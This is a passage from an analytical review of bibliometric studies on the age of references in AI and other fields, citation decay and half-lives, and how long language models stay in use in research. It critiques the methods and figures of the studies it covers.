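Nguyen and Eger's selection may also exaggerate the contrast. They took only the largest category from each main area of arXiv outside computer science, so one branch represents all of mathematics. The age of an arXiv paper's references is also counted from the year the paper was posted, while the age of a journal article's references is counted from the year of publication, by which time they may be a year or two older.

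The two studies also disagree about trends. In the arXiv data, the mean age of references in mathematics and particle physics rose. Wahle and colleagues report that the share of references more than ten years old has begun to fall in many fields, with mathematics down 2.8% from a peak in 2017 and linguistics down 4.6% from a peak in 2015. The difference in measures does not explain the disagreement about mathematics. A mean can rise while that share falls if the oldest references get older, but the median age in partial differential equations also rose, from 11 years in 2017 to 12 in 2022, which could hardly happen if a smaller share of references were over ten years old. The two samples must contain different kinds of mathematics papers.

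A series measured from its peak can only fall or stay level, so almost any field whose numbers fluctuate will show some decline. The average fall of 2.2% across 20 fields is therefore weak evidence of a trend in science as a whole. The falls of 12.8% in NLP and 5.5% in machine learning are larger and began around 2015, close to the turning point in the ACL papers.

The size of the NLP fall is unclear. The 12.8% figure could refer to mean age or to the share of old references, and it could be a relative decline or a number of percentage points. If it is a percentage-point drop in the share of old references, it nearly matches the drop from 30% to 17.5% that Singh and colleagues found. If it is a relative decline in that share, it is less than a third of the relative decline they found.

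### Differences within AI research

The age of a reference depends heavily on its subject. Wahle and colleagues found that when NLP papers cite other computer science works, those works are mostly four to ten years old, while works from outside computer science are more often ten to twenty years old. The mean is about 13 years for mathematics and linguistics, but 4.1 for engineering. This may be because knowledge of mathematics stays useful to a student for longer than knowledge of current NLP methods, or because NLP researchers cite a few mathematical classics and don't follow new work in mathematics. In the second case, the ages would be weak evidence of how long mathematical results stay useful.

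The age of references also varies by topic within NLP. Singh and colleagues grouped papers by common two-word phrases in their titles. Papers on word alignment (matching words between a text and its translation) and the Penn Treebank (a collection of grammatically annotated sentences) cited some of the oldest work, while papers with "question answering" or "language models" in the title cited some of the newest. Singh and colleagues pooled all years, so a topic that was popular mostly before 2014 will appear to have older references partly because NLP papers in general cited older work then.

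Journal articles cite older work than conference papers do. In the ACL Anthology, the average reference was 7.2 years old in journals and 5.9 in conference papers. One reason is the wait for publication, which Singh and colleagues put at 6 to 18 months for a journal. Another is the articles' length and purpose. In 2017, the average article in the journal *Computational Linguistics* cited 17 works at least 15 years old, while papers at the four conferences in Bollmann and Elliott's study averaged two to four. Machine learning researchers publish much of their best-known work at conferences, which lowers the average age of their references compared with sciences that rely on journals.

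Among ACL papers from 2000 onwards, mean reference age generally falls as the number of citations a paper has received rises. Papers from the 1990s show no such pattern. Singh and colleagues worry that new researchers learn from famous papers to ignore older work. But the pattern could arise without researchers imitating famous papers, because the first papers in a new area have little earlier work to cite and often become well known.

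Industry-funded papers also cite slightly newer work. Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, studied 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. They classified the papers by the funders thanked in the acknowledgements, using records from Scopus, a commercial citation database. For 2018 to 2022, the mean reference age was 4.79 years for industry-funded papers, 4.92 for papers with other funding, and either 5.03 (in the study's text) or 5.08 (in its table) for papers without recorded funding.

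With so many papers, the differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are tiny. The two funded groups differ by less than two months, and industry-funded and unfunded papers differ by about three months. The comparison does not adjust for subject, and 31% of the industry-funded papers are in NLP, where references are young. The unfunded group may also include a lot of industry research, since employees who write a paper as part of their job have no grant to acknowledge.

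Comparing whole institutions gives a much larger gap. In Wahle and colleagues' data, papers from companies such as Google, IBM and Microsoft had mean reference ages of five to seven years, while those from universities had means of up to about twelve. Government bodies fell in between. But the researchers chose the institutions by hand and did not separate papers by subject. Cornell University has historians and mathematicians as well as computer scientists, so much of the gap probably reflects differences in subject rather than funding.

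### Reference ages since 2022

The yearly series end too early to show what happened after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Bollmann and Elliott's figures stop in 2019, Singh and colleagues' in 2021, Nguyen and Eger's in 2022, and Wahle and colleagues' in 2023. No comparable series for machine learning seems to cover 2024 to 2026, but some newer studies give figures for single years.

*Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of how large language models choose citations, reports the youngest references. As a baseline, it measured the citations human authors made in 1,746 papers from three NLP conferences in 2025. On average, works that the citing papers disputed or tried to improve on were 2.25 years old, works cited in support were 2.93, and works mentioned as background were 3.07. The overall average, weighted by how often each kind occurs, is about 2.9 years, roughly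 half of the 5.5 years for ACL papers in 2019.

The true decline is probably smaller. Liu and colleagues counted a work each time a paper mentioned it, and the works mentioned most often tend to be newer. They also left out the 13% of citations that they could not match to a database record. If those works averaged 15 years old, the overall mean would be 4.5 years instead of 2.9. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) reports an average of 5.0 years for 2025 papers on measures for evaluating AI output and 3.6 for those on reward models. These figures suggest that references in AI papers have stayed recent, but the two studies differ too much in design to show whether the decline has resumed.

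If many researchers let language models choose their citations, references should get older. When Liu and colleagues removed citing sentences from the papers and asked six models to fill the gaps, the models picked older works than the human authors had. The difference was 1.6 to 3.3 years for works cited in order to argue against them.

So far, the authors who seem to use AI most have instead shifted toward citing newer work. *Earlier citation practices are linked to signs of artificial intelligence use* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) followed 71,133 authors from all sciences. Among authors whose abstracts showed at least as many signs of AI writing as expected, the mean reference age fell from 9.75 years before 2023 to 9.0 in 2025–2026. Among those with fewer signs than expected, it went from 10.5 years to 10.6.

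The second group already cited newer work before AI writing tools became common, so AI cannot have caused the whole difference. The gap then grew from 0.75 to 1.6 years, which might be an effect of AI or a continuation of older habits. The two studies are compatible, because Chen and colleagues looked for signs of AI only in abstracts, and someone can have a model polish an abstract but still choose every reference themselves.

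## How long published papers go on being cited

A student choosing which papers to master needs to know how long others will keep citing them. Diachronous studies, which follow papers forward in time, can show this, but reference ages cannot.

A paper's yearly citations usually rise, peak and then fall away slowly. Della Briotta Parolo, Pan and colleagues (2015), in *Attention decay in science*, followed papers in clinical medicine, molecular biology, chemistry and physics up to 2010, and found that citations typically peak two to seven years after publication. They concentrated on the most cited tenth of papers, because most others receive too few citations a year to give a smooth curve. For most of these papers, the decline after the peak fitted an exponential curve with a floor:

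$$c(t) = \beta e^{-\alpha t} + \gamma$$

Here $c(t)$ is the paper's yearly citations as a share of its best year, $\alpha$ is the rate of decay and $\gamma$ is a low plateau. Papers took more than twenty years on average to reach the plateau. Galiani and Gálvez, who summarise their work on VoxEU, also found a life cycle in every discipline after controlling for growth in the number of citations, although peak height varied a lot.

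### A model of one paper's citations

Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, tried to explain the curve for individual papers. In their model, a paper's chance of gaining another citation at time $t$ after publication is proportional to three things multiplied together:

$$\Pi(t) \propto \eta \, c(t) \, P(t)$$

The first, $\eta$, is the paper's fitness, which stands for how strongly other researchers respond to it. The model makes no attempt to judge the paper's merit. The second, which in this model is the total number of citations so far, reflects the fact that researchers are more likely to notice a paper that others already cite. The third is ageing, for which Wang and colleagues use a lognormal curve:

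$$P(t) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma t}\exp\left(-\frac{(\ln t - \mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

This curve climbs quickly and has a long tail. Solving the model gives the paper's total citations by time $t$:

$$c(t) = m\left(e^{f\,\Phi\left(\frac{\ln t - \mu}{\sigma}\right)} - 1\right)$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1, and $m$ is the average number of references in a new paper, which they set at 30. That leaves three numbers that differ from paper to paper:

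- Relative fitness, $f$, is the paper's fitness compared with that of other papers. (Wang and colleagues write it as λ, the symbol used above for the relevance decay rate.) It alone determines the lifetime total, $m(e^f - 1)$.
- Immediacy, $\mu$, controls when the citations arrive. The paper collects the bulk of them in a time of about $e^\mu$.
- Longevity, $\sigma$, controls how long the decline takes. A large value spreads the citations over many years.

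The estimates for one physics paper were $f = 2.87$, $\mu = 7.38$ and $\sigma = 1.2$, with time apparently in days. These values give about 500 citations over the paper's lifetime and an $e^\mu$ of 4.4 years.

The formula also implies that a paper's half-life, the time it takes to collect half of its lifetime citations, depends on its fitness. In the table, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ stay at the physics paper's values and only $f$ changes.

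| Relative fitness | Lifetime citations | Time to 100 citations | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 9 | never | 4.8 years |
| 1 | 52 | never | 6.3 years |
| 2.87 | 499 | 1,660 days | 11.0 years |
| 5 | 4,422 | 835 days | 16.3 years |

All four papers age in exactly the same way, but the successful ones are cited for longer because their early citations lead to later ones. Della Briotta Parolo and colleagues' data fit this pattern, with a decay rate nearly twice as high for papers ranked between the top 10% and the top 30% as for those in the top 10%. The half-life of famous papers is therefore a poor guide to how long an ordinary paper will be cited.

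Wang and colleagues tested the model on papers from the Physical Review journals and 12 other prominent journals. After they rescaled each paper's citation history using three numbers fitted to that paper, the histories followed a single curve. That is only moderately impressive, since three adjustable numbers can fit many shapes. In a harder test, they estimated the numbers from a paper's first five years and predicted its citations over the next 25. For physics papers from the 1960s, the actual count fell within the predicted range 93.5% of the time. Three older growth models underestimated citations for more than half of the papers by over two standard deviations.

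The success rate depends partly on how wide the predicted ranges were, and five years of noisy citations leave a lot of uncertainty. *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited* (2021) describes a later test in which the model predicted long-term citations well for two classes of paper. The model can't predict a revival, such as the new interest in old superconductivity papers after physicists discovered high-temperature superconductors in the 1980s.

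### Why half-lives seem to be both rising and falling

Studies of science as a whole appear to disagree about whether papers now last longer. Davis and Cochran found that the cited half-life of journals averaged 6.5 years and rose by 0.13 years annually between 1997 and 2013. Among journals with an unbroken record, it rose in 209 of 229 subject categories, and most of the exceptions were in chemistry and engineering. Della Briotta Parolo and colleagues, however, found that the more recently a paper's citations had peaked, the faster they fell.

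Both findings can be true because they concern different quantities. A journal's cited half-life is a synchronous measure, whereas Della Briotta Parolo and colleagues followed particular papers forward. (*Back to the past* mistakenly classes Davis and Cochran's study as diachronous.)

A young journal has no old papers for others to cite, so its cited half-life starts short and rises as the journal ages. Suppose a journal founded in 1990 publishes the same number of papers every year, and each paper's yearly citations fall at a rate of 0.10 a year. Its cited half-life would rise from 2.9 years in 1997 to 6.0 in 2013, or 0.19 years per year. Davis and Cochran's results fit this pattern. Journals with an unbroken record since 1997 had an average half-life of 7.1 years, rising by 0.13 a year. The rest, many of them added later, averaged 5.1 years, rising by 0.19 a year. Some of the increase must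 come from journals getting older, though the exact match with the example is a coincidence.

Growth in the number of papers also makes citations fall faster with age in a synchronous count than in a diachronous one. *Theory of citing* (2011) discusses data in which citations fell threefold over eight years of age in the synchronous count but only 1.3-fold in the diachronous one. The number of published papers had grown 2.3-fold in eight years, which accounts for the difference, since 1.3 times 2.3 is about 3. If both declines were exponential, citations would halve about every five years in the synchronous count and every 21 years in the diachronous one. According to *A mathematical theory of citing*, Motylev used a similar correction in 1989 to reject the idea that publications age faster in rapidly developing fields.

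The two kinds of measure may rank fields differently. Physics World's *Why some papers last longer that others* (1998) describes the astronomer Helmut Abt's survey of citations to papers in leading journals. Abt found a half-life of 6.4 years in geophysics and 29.3 in astrophysics, and linked the differences to paper length and how fast fields grow. Davis and Cochran's data show the reverse order, with 8.9 years for geochemistry and geophysics and 7.6 for astronomy and astrophysics. The journals and periods also differ, so the direction of the count may not be the only reason for the reversal.

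Davis and Cochran doubt that search engines and digital archives explain the rise in half-lives, because other researchers have traced the increase back to the 1960s. They suggest instead that funders have moved towards applied and incremental research, which leaves authors citing an ageing set of fundamental papers. They don't test this, and the ageing of the journals is a simpler explanation for at least part of the rise.

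The evidence that individual papers fade faster has a different weakness, right-censoring. Della Briotta Parolo and colleagues defined a paper's half-life by the last year in which it received at least half as many citations as in its peak year, and their data ended in 2010. A paper that peaked in 1970 could have a half-life of 25 years because of a late burst of citations, but one that peaked in 2000 could have a half-life of at most ten years, however often it was cited after 2010. This would make half-lives appear to fall over time even if papers had always aged in the same way.

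They also tried a definition much less affected by censoring, the first year in which citations fell to half their peak or below. With this definition, the downward trend disappeared and each field's half-life stayed roughly constant. They present this as a sign that an early drop in attention is inevitable, but it is also what one would expect if censoring had produced much of the original trend.

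Their other evidence, a rise in the decay rate $\alpha$, could also suffer from censoring. Someone who fits the curve to only ten years of data sees the steep early decline and may mistake the level at the end for the final plateau, which makes $\alpha$ too high. The choice of papers adds to the bias, because a paper from 2000 had to collect its citations quickly to be among the most cited tenth by 2010, while a paper from 1970 had forty years.

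These doubts also apply to the finding Traag described, that the speed-up vanishes when time is measured in papers published instead of years. With the first-drop definition, half-lives measured this way rose significantly. So whether papers fade after a fixed number of newer papers have appeared depends on the definition of half-life.

Not all forward counts show papers fading faster. Bouabid and Larivière (2013), in *The lengthening of papers' life expectancy*, applied a diachronous model to papers from several groups of countries, four famous journals and four broad fields, and found that papers were lasting longer. Longer reference lists could have contributed to this result. Higham and colleagues saw signs that newer physics papers become obsolete faster, but did not consider the result established. Together, the forward counts do not show that papers in general now have shorter lives.

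### Machine learning, classical AI and older computer science

The available studies mostly combine machine learning with classical AI (search, logic, planning and knowledge representation), so it is hard to tell whether citations to machine learning papers decline faster than citations to classical AI papers. The studies do allow some comparisons with theoretical computer science and mathematics.

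Davis and Cochran's subject categories give a picture of the years before the deep learning boom.

| Journal category, 1997–2013 | Mean cited half-life | Change per year |
|---|---|---|
| Particle physics | 5.9 years | +0.12 |
| Robotics | 6.4 years | −0.03 |
| Artificial intelligence | 6.9 years | +0.10 |
| Software engineering | 7.8 years | +0.07 |
| Computer science theory and methods | 8.1 years | +0.07 |
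| Logic | 8.9 years | +0.17 |
| Mathematics | 9.9 years | +0.03 |

Artificial intelligence had the shortest half-life of the seven categories whose names begin with "computer science", and theory and methods had the longest. But the gap between them was only 1.2 years, and half-lives in AI were rising. The true half-life for mathematics is probably longer than the reported one, because long half-lives were capped.

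These averages leave out most of the field's conference papers, and the AI category includes journals of both classical AI and machine learning. Comparing individual journals could also mislead. *Artificial Intelligence*, which published much of the classical work, dates from 1970 and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* from 2000, so age alone could give the older journal a longer cited half-life.

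#### Citations to arXiv papers

Conference papers and preprints are much better represented on arXiv. In *Scientometric engineering*, Okamura (2021) analysed citations to 1.59 million arXiv papers posted by the end of 2019. After removing the most cited 1% in each discipline, Okamura fitted an average curve with two parts, a temporary surge and a constant level that continues indefinitely. The last row of the table is derived from the fitted curves.

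| | Computer science | High-energy physics | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations per year at the peak | 2.08 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Citations per year in the long run | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Long-run level as a share of the peak | 18% | 29% | 49% |
| Time to receive half of the first 20 years' citations | about 5 years | about 6 years | about 8 years |

Annual citations to computer science papers fall furthest from their peak, but the peak is so high that an old computer science paper still receives more citations a year than an old paper in high-energy physics. Whether computer science papers are short-lived therefore depends on the measure used, relative decline or the number of citations they still receive.

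Okamura reports that high-energy physics papers receive more than half of their citations to date within three years, compared with under 30% for mathematics papers. The fitted curves reproduce both figures (51% and 29%) without their constant part. With it, high-energy physics papers receive about 30% of their first twenty years' citations within three years, and mathematics papers about 18%. The fields still differ, but high-energy physics papers go on being cited a good deal longer than the original figure suggests.

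Okamura also argues that obsolescence in computer science sped up between 2010 and 2019. The evidence is the time from posting to the peak of the surge, divided by the time from the peak to the surge's halfway point. This ratio rose from 0.38 to 1.37 in computer science, the largest increase of any discipline. It rose from 0.44 to 0.75 in mathematics and fell from 1.85 to 1.45 in high-energy physics. A higher ratio can result from either a faster decline or a slower rise, so it isn't enough to establish that papers are fading sooner.

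Using one curve for papers of different ages can also exaggerate how fast citations decline. The data on citations after twenty years come only from papers posted around 1999, while much of the data on the first few years comes from papers posted in the 2010s. If newer papers attract more citations at every age, the combined curve will have a high peak and a low tail, even if no single year's papers decline that steeply. Computer science is especially prone to this problem because it has grown rapidly. The data also combine all of computer science, from machine learning to the theory of algorithms.

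#### Conferences and subfields

*Sic Transit Gloria Manuscriptum* (Singh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2018), by a different team from the ACL Anthology study, compared parts of computer science directly. The team grouped 1.36 million papers by decade of publication and calculated each group's share of all computer science citations. Papers from 1971 to 1980 received 70.5% of the citations made in that decade, then 29.2%, 6.4% and 2.8% in the next three. Meanwhile, the share of citations to papers more than ten years old was rising, which is compatible with this decline because the number of such papers keeps growing.

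A fixed group of papers can receive a falling share of citations without being steadily abandoned, because the total number of citations may be growing. Between the 1980s and the 1990s, the share of computer science citations going to papers from the 1970s fell by a factor of 4.6. If computer scientists made 4.6 times as many citations in the 1990s as in the 1980s, the 1970s papers received the same number in both decades.

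The same problem affects their comparison of conferences. For each one, they calculated the average factor by which a group's share of the conference's citations fell from one decade to the next. The table adds the yearly rate this factor implies, assuming steady exponential change.

| Conference papers | Fall in share per decade | Implied yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning (ICML and NIPS) | 6.7-fold | 0.19 |
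| Information retrieval (SIGIR) | 5.6-fold | 0.17 |
| Databases (VLDB and ICDE) | 4.5-fold | 0.15 |
| Databases (SIGMOD) | 4.0-fold | 0.14 |

Papers from ICML and NIPS (now NeurIPS), the leading machine learning conferences, lost their share fastest. However, the yearly rate of loss is roughly $g + \lambda$, the conference's growth rate plus the rate at which its papers lose relevance. If ICML and NIPS grew about five percentage points a year faster than SIGMOD, their papers could have lost relevance at the same rate as SIGMOD's. The machine learning figure also rests on few data points, because NIPS first met in 1987 and the data end in 2010.

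Singh, Sarkar and colleagues found that citations declined most slowly in algorithms, out of the subfields they compared. They grouped machine learning with classical AI, data mining, language processing and information retrieval, so their results cannot separate machine learning from classical AI. Papers in older subfields of computer science sometimes age quickly. Shahzad and colleagues mention a 1995 study by Cunningham and Bocock that found rapid obsolescence in research on networks and operating systems.

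Another way to compare conferences is by the share of their papers that are still cited. In 2016, the computer scientist Lexing Xie plotted citation survival for dozens of conferences, using a method that Jacob Eisenstein had first applied to the main ACL conference. The survival rate at $X$ years is the share of sufficiently old papers that were cited at least once $X$ or more years after publication. At most conferences, about 80% of papers had been cited at least once. The share cited twenty or more years after publication ranged from 10% to 60% across conferences.

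Xie's charts cover ICML, NIPS, UAI (a conference on reasoning under uncertainty), IJCAI (a general AI conference that began in 1969), and STOC and FOCS, the main theory conferences. A software bug left out AAAI, the other large general AI conference. The charts end around 2015, so a twenty-year survival rate for NIPS covers only papers from the small meetings of the late 1980s and early 1990s.

Survival rates are also hard to interpret as a measure of ageing. A paper cited once in its twentieth year counts the same as one cited a thousand times that year. Survival can also rise with age, because fewer papers are old enough to be included at the later points on the curve. For the computer graphics conference SIGGRAPH, Xie reports a rate of 42% at five years (3,820 of 9,159 papers) and 50% at twenty (635 of 1,257). The rate also depends on which citing papers are counted. Xie counted citations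 from all academic publications and found a twenty-year rate of 40% for ACL, while Eisenstein counted only citations from the ACL Anthology and got 20%. About half of the surviving papers therefore survived only because of citations from outside the Anthology.

Theory papers seem to go on being cited longer than machine learning papers do. Journal half-lives, the decade counts, and the older references in algorithms papers all support this. How machine learning compares with classical AI is much less clear, and finding out would require tracking citations over time to papers published in the same years in both fields.

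### Faster citations

Machine learning papers now collect citations much faster than they used to. In *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied 106,622 papers published at 13 leading AI conferences between 2000 and 2024. Among papers with at least 25 citations, the average time to reach 25 fell from 1,150 days to about 700. For the most cited fifth of papers, the time to reach 100 citations fell during the 2010s from 1,100 days to 800 overall, and from 1,100 to 400 in computer vision.

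Li and colleagues attribute the speedup to the habit of posting preprints and code before a conference. They suggest that computer vision sped up most because its standard test datasets let other researchers build on new results quickly. Some of the speedup may come from how they measured it. If they count time from the conference but include citations to the preprint, earlier posting shortens the measured time. The growing number of papers also makes 100 citations easier to reach.

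Right-censoring exaggerates the trend in the latest years. A paper from 2023 could have 25 citations by 2025 only if it got them within about two years, whereas a slow paper from 2005 had about 20 years. This could account for part of the fall to 700 days. Censoring affects the computer vision result less, because that result ends with papers from 2019.

A faster rise in citations does not by itself show that they will decline faster. In Wang and colleagues' model, a paper with a relative fitness of 5 reaches 100 citations in 835 days, half the time taken by a paper with a fitness of 2.87. But the fitter paper has a longer half-life, 16.3 years rather than 11.0, even though the ageing part of the model is the same for both. Computer vision papers could be reaching 100 citations sooner only because they will end up with many more citations in total.

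Early citations to a journal's papers can be a poor guide to how many they eventually receive. Wang and colleagues compared papers of similar fitness from *Cell*, *PNAS* and *Physical Review B*. The *Cell* papers led in the first few years, but by year 20 the totals had nearly converged. They also found that the typical time for a *Cell* paper to collect its citations lengthened from 2.4 years to 4 between 1996 and 2005. The journal's impact factor, which counts only early citations, fell over roughly the same period, even though the expected lifetime total of a *Cell* paper rose from 366 citations to 573.

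Papers whose citations rise and fall quickly can still have lasting influence. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a large study, compared papers that used AI methods with papers that did not in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It excluded computer science and mathematics, where researchers develop the methods. Papers that used AI received 98.7% more citations per year on average. Their yearly citations rose faster and, after the peak, dropped faster. Later the rates of change became similar, but the AI papers received more citations at every age.

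The faster drop may not be evidence of a shorter half-life, because Hao and colleagues measured it as the change in the number of citations from one year to the next. If one paper's citations go from 10 to 8 and another's from 20 to 16, the second loses twice as many citations, but both lose 20%. The AI papers had almost twice as many citations, so they would drop almost twice as fast by this measure even if the two curves had the same shape. To find out which papers fade sooner, one would have to divide each curve by its own peak, as Della Briotta Parolo and colleagues did, and follow both sets of papers for the same number of years.

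## Counting use separately from mention

Researchers cite an existing model when they train a new system on top of it, and also when they list it among twenty others in an introduction. The half-lives and citation curves discussed so far give both citations the same weight. Measuring how long people keep using a work requires separating out adoption citations, which come from papers that use the work in their method.

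### Sorting citations by purpose

Most citations do not indicate that the citing paper used or extended the cited work. Valenzuela, Ha and Etzioni (2015), in *Identifying Meaningful Citations*, labelled 465 citations between papers in the ACL Anthology as related work, comparison, use or extension, and 14.6% were uses or extensions. If that share is typical, a paper could still receive about 85% as many citations after people stopped using or extending it.

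The distinction is fairly easy for people but hard to automate. Two experts agreed on 94% of the citations they both labelled. The team's classifier used clues such as how often the citing paper mentions the work, in which sections, and whether phrases like "we used" appear nearby. When the team set it to catch 90% of the important citations, about a third of the citations it flagged were incidental.

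*Measuring the Evolution of a Scientific Field through Citation Frames* (Jurgens et al., 2018) sorts citations into six purposes: background, motivation, use, extension, comparison and future work. Of the 1,969 citations Jurgens and colleagues labelled, 52% were background and 22% were uses or extensions, although they had deliberately searched for extra examples of the rarer purposes. Their classifier's F1 score, an accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect, averaged only 0.53 across the six purposes.

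### Whether use fades before mention

If people stop using a work before they stop mentioning it, a citation half-life overstates how long it stays in use. *The changing role of cited papers over time* (Lin, van Eck and colleagues, 2025) looked for such a shift in 883 papers from 2000 with at least 1,000 citations each, using the full text of 220,335 papers that cited them between 2000 and 2016.

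| How papers cited the 883 works | At first | By 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the work more than once | 37% | 25% |
| Mentions in the first third of the text | 36% | 56% |
| Mentions in the last third of the text | 37% | 19% |
| Mentions grouped with other references | 33% | 46% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that authors engage closely with a new paper and later cite it as background. This is plausible, but all 883 papers date from the same year, so the figures cannot separate the effect of a paper's age from general changes in how people cite. For example, longer reference lists could lead authors to group more references together.

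A single mention can also be a use, since an author who applies a standard method may name it only once. Lin and colleagues cite a study by Otto and others, which found that highly cited papers become more likely to be cited in methods sections as they age. Some papers may therefore be discussed less because researchers already know how to use them.

In machine learning, the references that matter most to a paper are slightly newer than the rest. Semantic Scholar marks some references as "highly influential", mainly based on how often the citing paper mentions them and the wording around those mentions. Nguyen and Eger found that these references were 0.8 years younger than the average reference across the arXiv categories they studied. In computer vision papers from 2022, highly influential references had a mean age of 5.1 years, compared with 5.9 for all references.

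Between 2013 and 2022, the influential references in AI papers became younger by about the same proportion as references in general. This counts against the idea that AI references became younger only because authors added recent papers as background, though the doubts about the 2013 figures apply here too.

*HLM-Cite* (Hao, Fan and colleagues, 2024) instead identifies "core" references without reading the papers. If paper B cites paper A, then A is a core reference of B when at least one later paper cites both. Core references shared more keywords with the citing paper than other references did, and the citing paper mentioned them more often.

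In their study of AI in the natural sciences, Hao and colleagues used this definition and found that the share of citations that are core falls as AI papers age. As an example of lasting influence, they cite a 1988 paper on a learning algorithm, which is a core reference in two diabetes prediction studies from 2020 and 2021.

Part of the fall must come from the definition, because paper C has to appear after paper B. If paper B cited a 1995 paper two years after its publication, there have since been almost thirty years for a paper C to appear, but if it did so 28 years after, there have been only a couple. The share of core citations would therefore drop in the latest years even if researchers used the 1995 paper in the same way throughout.

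### How long researchers use a language model

The most detailed study of adoption citations covers only language models. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) tracked 62 publicly available models released between 2019 and 2023, using 108,514 papers that cite them. GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI language model, classified each citing sentence, along with its neighbouring sentences, by whether the paper only mentioned the cited model, used it unchanged or trained it further. A paper counted as an adopter if at least one sentence showed use or further training as part of the research. Using a model to help write the paper did not count. Of the citing papers, 22,504 (21%) were adopters.

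Trišović defines two measures based on $u(\tau)$, the number of papers that adopt a model when it is $\tau$ years old. The time-to-peak, $\tau^*$, is the age at which $u$ is highest. The lifespan is the number of years around the peak during which $u$ stays at or above half its highest value.

Yearly counts jump around, so Trišović divided each model's counts by its best year and fitted a quadratic curve:

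$$\tilde{c}(\tau) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\tau + \beta_2\tau^2$$

When $\beta_2$ is negative, the curve is an upside-down U. It peaks at $\tau^* = -\beta_1/(2\beta_2)$, and if its height there is $H$, the time it spends above half of that height is

$$\ell = \sqrt{\frac{2H}{|\beta_2|}}$$

A sharper bend in the curve means a shorter lifespan. The curve is also symmetrical, so it can only represent a decline that mirrors the model's rise.

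Fifty-seven models peaked within the observed period. Each later release year was associated with a 27% shorter time-to-peak and a 23% shorter lifespan. The next table gives the peaks of the curves Trišović fitted to all models released in each year. The lifespans follow from the curvature of the same curves, with $H$ taken as 1.

| Release year | Years of data | Peak age | Peak age ÷ years of data | Lifespan | Lifespan ÷ years of data |
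|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 7 | 4.0 years | 0.57 | 5.8 years | 0.82 |
| 2020 | 6 | 3.4 years | 0.57 | 5.0 years | 0.83 |
| 2021 | 5 | 2.9 years | 0.58 | 3.7 years | 0.73 |
| 2022 | 4 | 2.0 years | 0.50 | 2.8 years | 0.69 |
| 2023 | 3 | 1.5 years | 0.50 | 2.1 years | 0.70 |

Release year predicted these measures far better than anything else about a model. Release year and size together accounted for 80% of the variation in time-to-peak and 92% in lifespan. Adding organisation type, training type, architecture and access through an online interface raised these figures only to 83% and just over 92%.

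The result for openness (whether anyone can download the model) is weak because 53 of the 55 models in the breakdown by type were open, leaving only two to compare them with.

### How much of the shortening is real

The classifier caught only 57.6% of the adoption sentences in a hand-labelled sample and wrongly flagged 6% of the background sentences as adoption. False positives add up in papers that discuss a model at length. If errors are independent, a paper with ten background sentences about a model has a 46% chance of at least one false positive. Trišović corrects for this by subtracting an estimated number of false adopters.

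If the classifier missed the same share of sentences every year, as Trišović assumes, the shape of a model's curve would not change. But Lin and colleagues found that highly cited papers get fewer mentions per citing paper as they age, from 1.8 to 1.4 on average. If the same happens to language models, the classifier is less likely to detect that a paper uses an old one. With independent errors, it would catch 82% of papers that describe their use in two sentences but only 58% of those that do so in one, so adoption would seem to fall faster than it does.

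The length of the record is a bigger problem. Trišović's data end in 2025, so a model from 2023 cannot show a peak at age four. The results in the table above closely follow the length of the record. The peak always comes at the midpoint or slightly later, and the lifespan always covers roughly 70% to 80% of the record. If the peak always fell at the same fraction of the record, time-to-peak would appear to shrink by about 19% per release year, only because the record shrinks from seven years to three.

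Trišović checks for an artefact of short records by leaving out the newest models. The estimate weakens but stays well away from zero. Trišović is wrong to argue that such an artefact would fall towards zero, because the remaining models still have records of different lengths. The last column below shows the estimate that the artefact alone would produce, given the number of models from each year.

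| Models included | Measured change in time-to-peak per release year | Change if the peak always fell at the same fraction of the record |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2023 | −27% | −19% |
| 2019–2022 | −24% | −17% |
| 2019–2021 | −18% | −15% |

The measured change is always larger than the artefact, but among the models with the longest records the difference is only about three percentage points. A better test would compare how adoption changed over the same length of record for every model, for example its first three years.

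Another check varies the threshold that defines lifespan from 30% to 70% of the peak. The yearly decline stays between 22% and 23%, which Trišović takes as a sign that the result is robust. But a quadratic curve almost guarantees this, because changing the threshold multiplies every model's lifespan by the same factor, so the percentage change from one release year to the next stays the same.

Trišović also fitted more flexible curves, which peaked at 4.3 years for 2019 models and 1.5 years for 2023 models. Counting each family of related models only once left the estimates almost unchanged. These checks make it unlikely that the result comes from the quadratic shape or from new versions replacing their own predecessors, but they don't address the length of the record.

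Trišović excludes models whose adoption was still rising, but there were only three, so excluding them matters little. However, the quadratic can fail to identify a rising model. Suppose 30 papers adopt a model in its first year, 90 in its second and 100 in its third. Adoption is still growing, but if the counts belong to ages 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, the curve through these three points peaks at an age of 2.2 years, and the model would count as past its peak.

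The choice of models also favours early peaks among the newest, because every model needed at least three years of observed adoption. A 2023 model could qualify only if papers adopted it in its release year and both following years, while a 2019 model could start slowly and still qualify.

Lifespans are even less certain than peaks because many older models have not yet reached the end of theirs. In 2025, RoBERTa and GPT-2, both from 2019, still had 79% and 78% as many adopting papers as in their best years. At least six of the thirteen models from 2019 were above half of their peak, so their lifespan estimates depend on extending the curve beyond the data. Some of this continued adoption may come from growth in the number of papers that use language models, since Trišović counts adopting papers, not their share of the total.

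There is still good reason to think some of the shortening is real. Trišović's age scale starts at 0.5, so the three observations of the 2023 models fall at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 years. Their average adoption fell between 2024 and 2025 by roughly 40% of the peak level, whereas the 2019 models were, on average, still gaining users at the same age. The length of the older record does not affect this comparison, but the condition for including models biases it, and so would any delay in adding papers from late 2025 to Semantic Scholar, which Trišović consulted in February 2026.

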